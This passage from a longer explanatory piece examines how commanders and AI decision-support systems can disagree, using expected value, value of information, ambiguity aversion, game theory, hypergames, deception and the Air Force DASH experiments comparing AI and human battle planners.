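The parties can also agree on the probability and split over values. Suppose both put it at 0.3. The system's designers scored a failed attempt on the bridge at 0, but the commander expects heavy losses there and scores it at −60. By the commander's figures the bridge is worth

0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (−60) = 52

which is less than the ford. By the system's figures it is worth 70. The commander's threshold has dropped to 0.25, because the bridge now risks losing 120 points to gain 40. A slightly better estimate of p would not end this dispute unless it fell below 0.25 or rose above 0.4.

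The commander does not have to defend the exact figure of −60. At p = 0.3, the ford is better for anyone who scores a failure below about −33, so the staff only has to decide whether a failure would be worse than that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also warns that such scales have no natural zero or unit, so nobody can compare two parties' scores without further assumptions. The staff can avoid this problem by discussing the difference in thresholds directly. This commander wants to be 75 percent sure that the bridge is open, while 60 percent is enough under the system's scoring.

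### What scouting is worth

The value of information is how much the expected result improves if the decision-maker learns something before choosing. Suppose scouts could report with certainty whether the bridge is defended. The commander puts the chance that it is defended at 0.5, and so expects that with scouting the unit would take the bridge half the time, for a result of 100, and the ford half the time, for a result of 60. The average is 80, compared with 60 for choosing the ford now, so perfect scouting is worth 20 to the commander. The system puts the chance at 0.2, which makes the average with scouting 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 60 = 92, compared with 80 for choosing the bridge now, so by its estimate scouting is worth 12.

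If the penalty for delaying the crossing to scout is 10 points, the commander and the system should both accept the delay. They would still choose different routes if the unit had to leave immediately, but they agree on the next order. If the penalty is 15 points, the commander should still wait, but the system should recommend going now.

The commander and the system can agree on the route but disagree about whether to scout it. The commander's estimate was 0.3 and the system's was 0.1, and both favored the bridge. Perfect scouting would raise the expected payoff by 18 at 0.3 but by only 6 at 0.1. If sending scouts lowers the payoff by 10, the commander should send them and the system should advise against it.

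Perfect scouting would settle even the dispute over values. Once the scouts reported, both parties would choose the same route, because both rank an open bridge above the ford and the ford above a defended bridge. Scouting would not settle the dispute if they ranked the known results differently, for example because the commander wanted to keep the bridge intact and the system's scoring ignored that. Perfect scouting is worth 28 to the commander who scores a failure at −60 and 18 by the system's scoring.

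Doctors face a similar choice among treating, testing and withholding treatment. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment without testing below the lower threshold and treat without testing above the higher one. Between them, the test is worth its risks. At the river, with perfect scouts and a delay penalty of 10, the unit should take the bridge immediately if p is below about 0.17 and the ford immediately if p is above 0.75. Estimates of 0.2 and 0.5 both fall between these thresholds, so both favor scouting first.

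Real scouts make mistakes. If they are right 80 percent of the time, their report is worth 10 points by the commander's estimate of 0.5 that the bridge is defended, and about 3 by the system's estimate of 0.2. A report that the bridge is clear would lower the commander's probability to 0.2 and the system's to 0.06, so both would favor the bridge. A report of defenders would raise them to 0.8 and 0.5, so both would favor the ford. The parties would agree on the route after either report, though their readings would still differ. Scouts who are right only 60 percent of the time are worth nothing to either party, because neither would have a reason to change routes. A report that the bridge is clear would lower the commander's probability only to 0.4, where the two routes are equally good, and a report of defenders would raise the system's only to 0.27, where the bridge is still better.

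This helps a staff sort its information. Cline, Evans and Harrington (2025), in *Priority Intelligence Requirement Management in Divisions and Corps*, describe U.S. Army intelligence staffs that receive so much sensor data that they struggle to pick out what is critical. A report that cannot move anyone's estimate across a threshold has no value for this decision. Better images of an enemy depot 40 kilometers away may matter tomorrow, but they will not help the unit choose between the bridge and the ford.

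*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of a signal, such as the system's assessment, as how much it could reduce expected losses if someone used it optimally. In practice, people may misread it or give it the wrong weight. The paper also separates the value of an AI signal alone from its value combined with what the person knows. For example, a very accurate system whose only input is the scouts' report adds nothing for a commander who has also read it.

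AI advice can also discourage people from seeking more information. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) models a decision-maker who receives advice and then chooses how much more information to buy. In this model, the advice can lower the quality of the final decision, measured before subtracting the cost of the information.

The river example can reproduce this result. A commander at 0.3 would accept a 10-point loss from delay to get perfect scouting, and would expect a crossing worth 88 before subtracting that loss. Now suppose a system's advice will move the commander to 0.1 three times out of four and to 0.9 otherwise. In either case, scouting is no longer worth 10 points, so the commander takes the bridge or the ford immediately, and the expected crossing is worth 82.5. The advice still helps overall, since scouting would have left an expected 78. But if the commander overestimated the loss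 from delay and it was really 3 points, skipping the scouts was a mistake.

### Waiting and reversible steps

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone who maximizes expected value will always look at free evidence that may bear on a decision. In combat, though, gathering evidence usually takes time. If every ten minutes of delay loses 3 points, the commander, with a probability of 0.5, should wait up to 67 minutes for a perfect report, and the system, with a probability of 0.2, should recommend waiting no more than 40. They could agree in advance to send the scouts and to choose a route without their report if it has not arrived after 40 minutes.

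The harm from delay rarely rises this evenly. It may be close to zero until the last moment when the unit can still cross before dawn, and then jump. The scouts' report also goes out of date, and the enemy can use the time to occupy the bridge.

Taking a reversible step while waiting can reduce the harm from delay. Suppose the roads to the bridge and the ford divide a few kilometers short of the river. The unit can drive to the fork while the scouts work, so the delay lowers the expected result by 5 points instead of 10. The expected result of waiting then rises from 70 to 75 by the commander's estimate and from 82 to 87 by the system's. The unit can take this step without settling the disagreement, because both plans include driving to the fork.

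However, the step has to be reversible in practice. A long column on a narrow road may need an hour to turn around, and the enemy may notice it. A commander whose force is halfway across an open field has largely made the decision, even if the move was ordered as a preliminary step.

### Choosing without probabilities

All these calculations assume that the figures 0.5 and 0.2 are meaningful. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) criticizes researchers who give exact predictions based on assumptions they cannot support. He calls such predictions "dueling certitudes" when they contradict each other. He proposes reporting the range of answers that the data and credible assumptions allow. At the river, if the system reported a range of 0.1 to 0.3, it would favor the bridge, because the whole range lies below 0.4. If it reported 0.1 to 0.6, the evidence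 would not settle the choice, even though the middle of the range is below the threshold.

Some decision rules use no probabilities. Maximin selects the option with the best worst-case outcome. Minimax regret selects the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is how far an option falls short of the best choice for the actual situation. A unit at the ford has a regret of 40 if the bridge turns out to be open, and a unit that tried the bridge has a regret of 60 if it is defended.

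| Option | Bridge undefended | Bridge defended | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the bridge | 100 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Take the ford | 60 | 60 | 60 | 40 |

Maximin and minimax regret both favor the ford here, but they can lead to different choices. If the ford were worth only 30, maximin would still favor it, since the bridge's worst outcome is 0. Minimax regret would favor the bridge, because the largest regret would be 30 for the bridge and 70 for the ford.

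A commander who uses maximin or minimax regret to avoid trusting the system's probability of 0.2 is still acting as though some other probability were correct. In this example, maximin leads to the same choice as being certain that the bridge is defended. With two options and two possible situations, minimax regret leads to the same choice as giving each situation a probability of 0.5.

The economist John Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, made the best-known case that maximin is too cautious. He imagined someone in New York choosing between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. Because the plane might crash, anyone following maximin must take the dull job, however unlikely a crash is. Harsanyi accepted that following maximin is sometimes sensible, but only where expected value gives the same or nearly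 the same result. At the river, the two rules lead to the same choice when p is 0.5. When p is 0.01, following maximin still means using the ford and giving up 39 points.

Some philosophers defend stronger caution when the worst outcome is a catastrophe. Expected value theory assumes that a small enough chance of any outcome, however bad, could be worth taking. A commander whose unit is the last one defending a city might reject that assumption, but almost any order carries some chance of losing the unit, including an order to stay put. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz goes further than Harsanyi. He thinks all rules for deciding without probabilities are bad, and so concludes that a rational person can always assign some probabilities.

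Minimax regret is less extreme than maximin, but adding an option that it rejects can change which of the others it chooses. Suppose the system proposes landing troops by helicopter beyond the bridge, worth 130 if the bridge is undefended and −20 if it is defended. The largest regrets are now 60 for the bridge, 70 for the ford and 80 for the landing. The rule rejects the landing but now chooses the bridge instead of the ford. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) finds such reversals very widespread under minimax regret. They could be a particular problem for software that generates dozens of options, since the length of the list could affect the decision.

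The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954. Manski's earlier *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) replies that such consistency is not a virtue in itself. When minimax regret gives a single answer, no other option is at least as good in every situation and better in some. That is a fair defense of the rule's results, but a commander would still find it hard to explain to a subordinate why adding a helicopter landing to the options, only to reject it, had moved the attack to the bridge.

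### Ellsberg's urns

Many people trust a probability only partly. Ellsberg, who worked at RAND, an American research institute with close military ties, described two urns with 100 balls each. One has 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other has red and black balls in an unknown ratio. A person names a color, draws a ball, and wins $100 if it is that color. Most people don't mind which color they bet on, but whichever it is, they prefer to draw from the urn with the known ratio.

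No set of probabilities can explain this preference. Someone who prefers the known urn when betting on red seems to think red is less than 50 percent likely in the unknown urn, which would make black more than 50 percent likely. Yet the same person also avoids the unknown urn when betting on black. Decision theorists call this ambiguity aversion, a preference for known probabilities over unknown ones. Some people would choose the known urn even if it had 49 winning balls and 51 losing ones.

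Ellsberg proposed a rule that describes such choices. Each option receives the score

ρ × (expected value on the best estimate) + (1 − ρ) × (lowest expected value that still seems reasonable)

where ρ, between 0 and 1, is the person's confidence in the best estimate. Suppose the commander and the system both estimate that the bridge is defended with probability 0.3, and both score a failure at 0. The commander's estimate rests on two old reports, however, and 0.5 would also be reasonable. The bridge is worth 70 on the best estimate and 50 on the worst reasonable one. With ρ at 1/4 it scores 55 and the commander takes the ford. With ρ at 3/4 it scores 65 and the commander takes the bridge. The system maximizes expected value and recommends the bridge in both cases. The two parties can therefore choose differently even with the same best estimate and the same values.

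Ellsberg listed conflicting opinions and the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent among the causes of ambiguity. On this account, a commander who learns that the system disagrees may keep the same estimate of the enemy but have less confidence in it, and so choose the ford instead.

Critics say that this rule counts the bad outcomes twice, since the best estimate already includes them. Ellsberg answered that people know their best estimate may rest on little evidence, and that it is sensible to want protection against a bad estimate when the stakes are high. Several experts kept their choices after reflection, including the statistician Leonard Savage, whose own axioms those choices violated. But Ellsberg also saw that his rule favors familiar methods, sometimes at high risk. A commander might prefer a frontal attack with well-known losses to a better plan from a new system simply because the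 plan is untried.

It is unclear how common this behavior is. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) found that people's choices fit expected value theory as well under uncertainty as under risk. But alternative theories had more room to explain choices under uncertainty, and people varied considerably. A staff should not assume that its commander is averse to ambiguity.

A language model may tend to avoid options with unknown odds. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered several models a choice between an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls and one with 50 balls in an unknown ratio. Most of the models chose the known urn nearly every time, far more often than people typically do. Steering two of the models toward sadness weakened the preference. These were small open models, so larger ones may behave differently. But a planning tool built on a language model might recommend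 the ford because of a general tendency to avoid unknown odds, and the commander could mistake that for evidence about the bridge.

### An option acceptable under both readings

The staff can start with the options and ask under which conditions each would fail, without first settling on a probability. Researchers associated with RAND developed this approach, called robust decision-making, for problems where the parties do not know or cannot agree on the probabilities. The aim is to find an option that performs acceptably under all the plausible readings, even if it is not the best under any of them.

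Suppose there is no time to scout, and the estimates are again 0.5 and 0.2. Someone proposes sending one company to the bridge and the rest of the unit to the ford. If the bridge is open, part of the unit crosses quickly, and the plan is worth 80. If it is defended, the company has to withdraw, and the plan is worth 50.

| Option | Expected value at the commander's 0.5 | Expected value at the system's 0.2 |
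|---|---|---|
| Take the bridge | 50 | 80 |
| Take the ford | 60 | 60 |
| Divide the unit | 65 | 74 |

Dividing the unit is the best option on the commander's reading and scores only 6 points below the best option on the system's. It beats the ford whenever p is below 0.67 and the bridge whenever p is above about 0.29. The disagreement over p therefore doesn't have to be resolved if a 6-point loss is acceptable. Minimax regret also favors dividing the unit, which has a largest regret of 20. Maximin favors the ford, whose worst outcome scores 60, compared with 50 for dividing the unit.

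Other rules also work with a range of probabilities, here 0.2 to 0.5. The most cautious one compares each option's lowest expected value. With only the bridge and the ford available, it favors the ford, 60 to 50. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this rule "arguably much too cautious" because it ignores how good the bridge might be. A variant averages each option's lowest and highest values, with a chosen weight on each, and would favor the bridge unless the lowest received at least two-thirds of the weight. The philosopher Isaac Levi would accept any option that is best for at least one probability in the range. Both the bridge and the ford qualify, so his rule establishes only that either choice is defensible. None of these rules merges the two estimates into one, which is a separate problem.

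Robust decision-making depends on having a good set of options. If the unit were too small to divide, the staff would have to choose between the bridge and the ford. Someone also has to decide what counts as acceptable, and a commander who cannot risk losing a company might reject the divided plan despite its score. When the probabilities are well established, accepting a lower expected value for robustness may be a waste.

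The commander and the system can also overlook the same possibility. Both might have considered only whether troops are defending the bridge, when the enemy has mined it and left, a case that no probability between 0.2 and 0.5 describes. The staff could set aside some probability for problems nobody has thought of. If there were a 20 percent chance of some other obstacle that made the bridge worth 0, and p were 0.3 otherwise, the bridge's value would fall from 70 to 56, and the ford would be the better choice.

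## How does a thinking enemy change the choice?

In the river example, the unit's plans had no effect on the probability that the bridge was defended. A real enemy tries to work out where the attack will come and moves its troops to meet it. The attackers know this and try to predict where those troops will go. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices that depend on one another in this way.

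### Capabilities and intentions

A commander can plan against everything the enemy is able to do (planning against capabilities) or against what the enemy will probably do (planning against intentions). In *Military Decision and Game Theory*, Haywood (1954) compared U.S. military doctrine with John von Neumann's theory of games. The doctrine told commanders to choose the course of action with the greatest promise of success in view of the enemy's capabilities. Haywood considered this doctrine conservative. It resembles maximin because the commander looks at the worst the enemy could do to each option.

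Planning against an enemy's capabilities protects against surprise. Cantwell (2003), in *Can Two Person Zero Sum Game Theory Improve Military Decision-Making*, repeats Haywood's example of Pearl Harbor, where American strategy in 1941 did not account for Japan's ability to bomb Hawaii. But Cantwell, a U.S. Army officer, also notes that a force seldom has enough troops to cover everything the enemy could do and still gather overwhelming strength in one place.

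Most staffs therefore use both approaches. According to the CIA's *Notes on Intelligence Estimates*, an intelligence officer should report the enemy's capabilities and, where the evidence allows, how likely the enemy is to use each one. A commander and a decision-support system can disagree simply because one is planning for the worst case and the other for the most likely one.

### The Battle of the Bismarck Sea

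In early 1943 the Japanese navy had orders to move troops from Rabaul, on the island of New Britain, to Lae in New Guinea. Bainbridge (2016), in *Battle Strategies in the Bismarck Sea*, explains that radio intercepts gave the Americans the convoy's origin, destination and date, but not its route. The convoy could sail north of New Britain, where the weather was bad, or south, where it was clear. Either route took three days. General George Kenney, who commanded the Allied air forces in the area, could concentrate his search aircraft on only one route.

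Haywood measured the result in days of bombing. The Allies would lose about a day by searching the wrong route, and another to bad weather in the north.

| Kenney's choice | Convoy sails north | Convoy sails south |
|---|---|---|
| Search north | 2 days | 2 days |
| Search south | 1 day | 3 days |

This is a zero-sum game, in which whatever one side gains the other loses. Kenney wanted as many days of bombing as possible, and the Japanese wanted as few as possible. If Kenney searched north, the convoy would face two days of bombing on either route. If he searched south, it would face one day on the northern route and three on the southern. Sailing north was therefore never worse for the Japanese and could be much better. If the convoy sailed north, Kenney would get two days of bombing by searching north but only one by searching south.

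Searching north and sailing north form an equilibrium, which game theorists also call a saddle point, because neither side can gain by changing only its own choice. Kenney's maximin choice is also to search north, since that guarantees two days and searching south guarantees only one.

Now suppose that Kenney has two advisers. One puts the chance of the southern route at 30 percent and the other at 70 percent. If q is that chance, the expected results are

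search north = 2

search south = (1 − q) × 1 + q × 3 = 1 + 2q

Searching south has the higher expected value only if the probability that the convoy is there exceeds 50 percent. The first adviser expects 1.6 days from searching south and recommends north, while the second expects 2.4 days and recommends south. Under maximin, both recommend north, because maximin doesn't use their probabilities. Haywood wanted to use game theory to analyze the risk of departing from doctrine. Here, the risk of searching south instead of north is losing a day if the convoy is not there, against gaining a day if it is.

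The second adviser also needs to justify the estimate of 70 percent, because the Japanese could not do better by sailing south. Perhaps they had misread the weather forecast or had some purpose besides avoiding air attack. They might also have felt certain that Kenney would search north, which would make the two routes equally bad. A system that estimated q only from the routes of earlier convoys would leave out this reasoning.

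Kenney searched the northern route, and the convoy took it. The U.S. Air Force officer Nowland records that Fifth Air Force aircraft attacked and stopped the convoy on 3 March. These choices match the equilibrium, but that does not prove that either side reasoned this way. A later paper, *Military Decision, Game Theory and Intelligence*, argues that facts revealed long after 1954 affect both Haywood's account of the history and the core of his argument. Good intelligence can change the right choice. If Kenney had read a reliable order sending the convoy south, planning against capabilities would have lost him a day of bombing.

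### The Avranches gap

Haywood's second case has no such stable pair of choices. In August 1944, American troops broke out of Normandy through a narrow gap at Avranches, between the German army and the sea. General Omar Bradley could use his reserve to reinforce the gap, send it east to threaten the Germans' line of retreat, or hold it back for a day to see where it was needed. The German commander, Field Marshal Günther von Kluge, could attack toward the gap or withdraw. The scores below are illustrative, and higher numbers are better for the Americans.

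| Bradley's choice | Germans attack | Germans withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforce the gap | 2 | 3 |
| Send the reserve east | 1 | 5 |
| Hold the reserve back | 6 | 4 |

Holding the reserve back is better for Bradley than reinforcing the gap whether the Germans attack or withdraw, so he can rule out reinforcing. That leaves holding the reserve or sending it east. Whichever he chooses, and whatever the Germans choose, one side would do better by switching. If the Germans expect Bradley to hold, they should withdraw. If Bradley expects them to withdraw, he should send the reserve east. If they expect that, they should attack, and if he expects an attack, he should hold.

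A mixed strategy breaks the circle by choosing among the options at random, with fixed probabilities. Let x be the probability that Bradley sends the reserve east. The expected results are

if the Germans attack: 1x + 6(1 − x) = 6 − 5x

if the Germans withdraw: 5x + 4(1 − x) = 4 + x

These are equal, at about 4.33, when x is one-third. The Germans then gain nothing by guessing, because either choice gives them the same expected result. Always holding the reserve back guarantees only 4. By the same method, the Germans should attack with a probability of one-sixth.

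Choosing at random helps because it makes a commander unpredictable, and secrecy can do that without a die. Secrecy is also easier to accept for a commander like Bradley, who fought this battle only once and would not want to tell an inquiry that he had rolled a die to place his reserve. Cantwell notes that when a game has no saddle point, each side can gain by learning the other's plans or by misleading the other about its own. Kenney could have announced that he would search the northern route and still had two days of bombing, but if Bradley had announced that he was sending his reserve east, the Germans could have attacked and cut off the troops beyond the gap.

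Bradley held the reserve back. Hitler ordered the Germans to attack, the Americans kept the gap open, and the Allies then nearly surrounded the German army. A forecast of what a prudent field marshal would do could have been wrong, because Hitler could overrule him.

### Predictable advisers

An enemy can exploit an adviser whose recommendations it can predict. Suppose a decision-support system estimates the chance of an attack from the enemy's recent behavior and always recommends the option with the highest expected value. With the Avranches scores, it will recommend sending the reserve east whenever that chance is below one-sixth. An enemy that understands this can withdraw from nine small fights out of ten. The system's estimate then falls to 10 percent, which gives sending the reserve east an expected value of 4.6 and holding it 4.2. If the commander follows the recommendation and the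 enemy then attacks, the score is 1.

A system that always recommended holding would be just as predictable, but the result would never be worse than 4. The forecasting system is more vulnerable because the enemy controls the evidence it uses. An officer who always prepares for the previous battle has the same weakness. Software adds another risk because an enemy that obtained a copy could test it against thousands of situations and find a trick that might work on every headquarters using it.

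Randomized recommendations would help only if commanders followed them, because the enemy needs to predict only the final order. If a system recommends sending the reserve east one time in three, and a cautious commander overrides that recommendation every time, the reserve always stays put.

Cantwell tried to bring mixed strategies into ordinary staff work. His example was the 1914 Tannenberg campaign, in which a German army in East Prussia faced two Russian ones. He paired four German courses of action with six Russian ones and ranked the 24 combinations from 1, the worst for Germany, to 24, the best. A computer program found the optimal mix for the Germans, which was to defend along the Vistula River 92.3 percent of the time and attack the northern Russian army 7.7 percent of the time.

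The decimals are misleading because the program treated ranks as if they were amounts. After he removed the inferior options, six outcomes were left, with ranks of 2, 3, 9, 10, 15 and 18. Raising the 10 to 14 doesn't change their order, but it increases the recommended share of attacks from 8 to 29 percent. A staff that can only rank outcomes can still rule out options that are worse in every case and check for a saddle point, but it can't calculate a reliable mix.

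Cantwell also ruled out the plan the Germans actually used, which was to attack in the south while a thin force held the north, because in his table defending along the Vistula was better against every Russian option. He notes that some historians think the attack succeeded because the Russians failed to press their advantage in the north. An enemy that made full use of its capabilities might have defeated it.

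### When each side is playing a different game

Kenney and the Japanese could have drawn the same table, but opponents often can't. Cantwell points to the 1991 Gulf War, after which the allies claimed to have met all their objectives and Saddam Hussein's government claimed victory because it had survived. He also repeats a story that Allied air planners in the Second World War did not target Germany's electrical grid because they assumed it had as much spare capacity as the American one, when it had far less.

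In 1977, the researcher Peter Bennett proposed hypergames to describe such conflicts. A hypergame replaces the single shared game with one for each side, containing the players, options and preferences that this side believes to be real. Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025), in *A Survey on Hypergame Theory*, write this as

H = (N, {Gᵢ}), where Gᵢ = (Nᵢ, Aᵢ, Rᵢ)

Here N is the set of real players and Gᵢ is the game as player i perceives it. Nᵢ contains the players that i knows about, Aᵢ the combinations of actions that i thinks possible, and Rᵢ the preferences that i attributes to each player. *Hypergame Theory* (Kovach, Gibson and Lamont, 2015) points out that an enemy's move can look irrational in one side's game but be rational in the enemy's own.

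Bennett and Malcolm Dando applied the idea to the fall of France in 1940. *HYPANT* (Brumley, 2003) summarizes their analysis. The French believed that Germany could attack either through Belgium in the north or against the Maginot Line, the fortifications on the border, and they had a plan for each. They had dismissed an attack through the forested Ardennes as infeasible, but the Germans chose that route. The invented scores below, where higher is better for France, illustrate how this oversight affected the French plan.

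| French choice | Attack in the north | Attack on the Maginot Line | Attack through the Ardennes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move north | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Defend the Maginot Line | 1 | 5 | 0 |

The French saw only the first two columns. In those, Germany does better by attacking in the north whatever France does, so France should move north. That is also France's maximin choice, with a guaranteed score of 3. Once the third column is included, France loses heavily with either choice. Bennett and Dando concluded that the French plan was faultless for the game the French thought they were playing. Planning against an enemy's capabilities protects only against the capabilities the planner has listed. To be safe against the third column, the French would have needed another option, such as a strong reserve behind the Ardennes.

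### Three readings

A headquarters with a decision-support system has to deal with the commander's, the system's and the enemy's readings of the situation. Suppose the French commander, whose list of German options left out the Ardennes, had used a system whose list included it. The commander would have seen a plan with a guaranteed score of 3, while the system would have found no safe plan. To resolve the disagreement, the commander would have needed to compare the two lists. Arguing about whether the Germans were more likely to attack Belgium or the Maginot Line would not have helped.

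The commander's list could also be the better one. A system may classify a forest as impassable to tanks because its map data show no wide roads, while an officer who has walked there knows tanks can use the logging tracks. Both lists may omit the same route, just as neither reading included the mines in the river example. This is more likely if the system's designers took its list from the army's own terrain studies.

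The enemy also has beliefs about how the commander and the system each read the situation. Hypergame theorists sort such beliefs into levels. At the first level, each party has its own game and does not realize that the others' games differ. At the second, at least one party knows that they may differ, and each party's model includes the games it thinks the others are playing. At the third, the parties also model what the others believe about everyone else's games. Brumley gives the number of games to analyze as pⁿ, for p players and n levels. If the commander, the system and the enemy each count as a player, there are 3 games to analyze with one level, 9 with two and 27 with three. An enemy reasoning at the higher levels might ask what the system will recommend and whether this commander usually follows its recommendations.

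This use of the theory is still mostly an idea. Kovach and colleagues note that a player in the models may be a person, a machine or an AI. But Trencsenyi and colleagues reviewed 49 studies and listed the study of misalignment between humans and AI agents among the unexplored uses of hypergames.

### Deception

An enemy can create a disagreement between a commander and a system on purpose, or by accident while trying to fool only one of them. In the river example, the bridge was the better choice if the chance it was defended was below 40 percent. Suppose the commander and the system both initially put that chance at 30 percent, and a drone then sends back pictures of armored vehicles beside the bridge.

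The system's designers assumed that a drone would see vehicles at 80 percent of defended bridges and 20 percent of undefended ones. The pictures are then four times as likely if the bridge is defended as if it is not, so the system raises its estimate that the bridge is defended to 63 percent and recommends the ford. The commander has heard that this enemy owns inflatable tanks and would put them at half of its undefended bridges. The drone would then see vehicles at 60 percent of undefended bridges, making the pictures only 1.33 times as likely if the bridge is defended. The commander's estimate rises to only 36 percent, so the commander chooses the bridge.

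The commander and the AI system had the same prior and saw the same pictures, but they disagree about whether the enemy arranged the scene. If the enemy put decoys at three-quarters of its undefended bridges, the drone would see vehicles equally often at defended and undefended bridges, so its pictures would not help tell them apart. Kovach and colleagues describe a model in which a defender has three units to protect two locations and can reveal, hide or misrepresent them. Deception in this model can likewise make the attacker's sensors useless.

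Suspicion can also be a mistake. If the rumor about inflatable tanks is false, the system's 63 percent is the better estimate. The bridge is then worth 37 and the ford 60, so the commander loses 23 points by choosing the bridge. An enemy might spread such a rumor to make its opponents doubt accurate reports.

An AI system may be better than a commander at noticing physical inconsistencies. If it has the right sensors and its designers included decoys among its categories, it can compare every image from the past week and flag vehicles that have not moved, left tracks or given off heat. The commander may be better at asking why an enemy that usually hides its tanks has parked them in the open.

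But commanders are also traditional targets of deception. Brumley recounts that before the D-Day landings of 1944, the Allies bought maps of the Calais region and let the Germans find out. The Germans came to believe that Calais was the real target and that a landing in Normandy would be a feint. In the three-level hypergame analysis, the Germans also thought they had fooled the Allies about where they would defend. An accurate report of troops landing in Normandy could then fit their belief that the landing was a feint. An AI system that gave more weight to the number of ships off Normandy might have disagreed with the German commanders, but the Allies could have planted false data for it as well.

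### The Battlespace experiments

The U.S. Army Research Laboratory built a simple war game, ARL Battlespace, to develop AI advisers that could deal with uncertainty, deception and several opponents at once. Hung, Hare and colleagues (2022), in *Final Report of DEVCOM ARL Director's Future Ventures (FY21)*, describe it as a chess-like game with separate boards for land and air. Each player has a soldier, a tank, a truck, an airplane and a flag. Each unit can see only one square away, but teammates can share what they see. The game has two versions. In Capture the Flag, a team wins by taking all the enemy's flags, and in Annihilation, by destroying all the enemy's ground units.

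Five people, taking turns in pairs, played 20 games against two computer agents that chose their moves at random. The researchers counted how often the people made each kind of move and built simple agents that drew moves with the same frequencies. They then ran 1,000 games each of Capture the Flag and Annihilation between pairs of these agents and pairs of random ones. The first version of the agents, which distinguished only between living and dead units, won 84.5 percent of the Capture the Flag games and 76.9 percent of the Annihilation games. A second version, which also took into account whether a unit could see a friend or an enemy and whether the team had found a flag, won 89.4 and 82.3 percent.

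Even a crude imitation of human play therefore did much better than random moves, and a little information about the situation improved it further. But the test had no thinking enemy. The random agents did not try to predict anyone's moves or set traps, and the imitating agents did not play against people. The project also did not test whether the agents' advice would help a commander.

Hung and colleagues designed scenarios with deception but report no results from them. In one, soldiers fire missiles through the left of two gaps in a wall so that the enemy will expect an attack there, while tanks prepare to go through the right one. In another, a cyberattack adds false tanks to the enemy's picture of the battlefield to reinforce the impression that the real missiles create. The researchers suggest that false missiles might work less well than false tanks, or even backfire. They also expect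 a decoy's effect to depend on how close it is to the commander it is meant to fool and how much it matters to that commander's decision.

The imitating agents would probably have struggled in such scenarios. They used a kind of mixed strategy, but its probabilities came from people playing against random opponents and had not been calculated to withstand an enemy who knew them. In Annihilation, the agents fired so often that they sometimes hit their own side. An opponent who noticed this could have kept away and let friendly fire cause more of their losses.

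## How do AI plans and choices compare with those of human officers?

The agents in ARL Battlespace played only against random opponents, so their results cannot show how software compares with trained officers. The U.S. Air Force has made that comparison in a series of experiments called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Most participants were air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight.

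### Choosing weapons in DASH 2

In DASH 2, held in Las Vegas in July 2025, crews had to choose a weapon for a target that had already been identified, considering the target, the forces available, the weather and the risk to civilians. During the two-week event, six companies and one military team watched crews do this unaided, then wrote software that ranked the available weapons.

According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), AI software answered in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as crews working alone, with about the same accuracy. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. About 70 percent of one company's recommendations were valid, though a single correction would have raised that above 90 percent. At 70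 percent, a list of 300 options would include 90 invalid ones, so a crew would depend heavily on the software's ranking.

Officials gave different figures for the same experiment. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, said the machines were 16 times faster, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude recalls that the machines produced ten options in eight seconds, while humans produced three in 16 minutes. That would make the machines 120 times faster. Some of these figures may describe the software alone and others a crew using it. They all favor the machines on speed and number of options, but they don't establish exactly how much faster the machines were.

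Claude also said that some of the options would not have worked, and gave the example of software choosing an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for cloud. The War Zone's headline calls such errors hallucinations, a word that usually refers to false information generated by a language model. Overlooking cloud is a different error, and it can be harder to catch because someone has to think of checking the weather, whereas a crew can check a made-up missile against an inventory.

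### Whole plans in DASH 3

In DASH 3 that September, American, Canadian and British personnel and the AI tools had to produce complete courses of action. Some problems were routine for an air force, such as planning an airstrike or rerouting aircraft whose base had been damaged. Others were less familiar, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship adrift at sea.

In the Air Force's account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley reports that people typically took about 19 minutes to produce their options, and that 48 percent of those options were viable and tactically valid. The AI systems took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best system's options met the same standard.

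This comparison is between the best AI system and typical human performance. The highest of several scores tends to overstate a system's ability, because the top scorer has usually had some luck. If seven systems each produced valid options 80 percent of the time, and evaluators checked 20 options from each, the highest score would average about 91 percent. Luck of that size, about 11 points, would not explain a gap of 49 points unless the evaluators checked very few options. The result is good evidence that one system did much better than a typical crew on these problems, but it provides little evidence about the other systems or the best crew.

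The crews also worked under unusual handicaps, several of which Ohlund described in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organizers deliberately chose problems outside the crews' normal training and put them under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, including tables of missile and jammer performance, but people forgot or misremembered them under stress.

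The winning company, by contrast, had cleaned up the data and spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. Some of the 97 percent reflects this careful human preparation, which a staff might not have time to repeat when the data change during a battle. The test also does not show how the software would compare with an experienced staff doing its usual work, although unfamiliar problems were a reasonable choice because real wars are unfamiliar and stressful too.

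The Air Force judged the options itself, and its account omits the criteria and whether the evaluators knew which options came from software. An outside evaluation would be useful because the Air Force is developing these tools for its own use and its public affairs staff wrote the account, although Ohlund volunteered many of the caveats himself.

"Viable" is also a minimum standard. In the river example, the commander and the system disagreed about whether the bridge or the ford was better, though both might have been viable. A high share of viable options would not settle such a dispute. According to Ohlund, none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use, and generating options is only one of 13 steps toward an executable plan.
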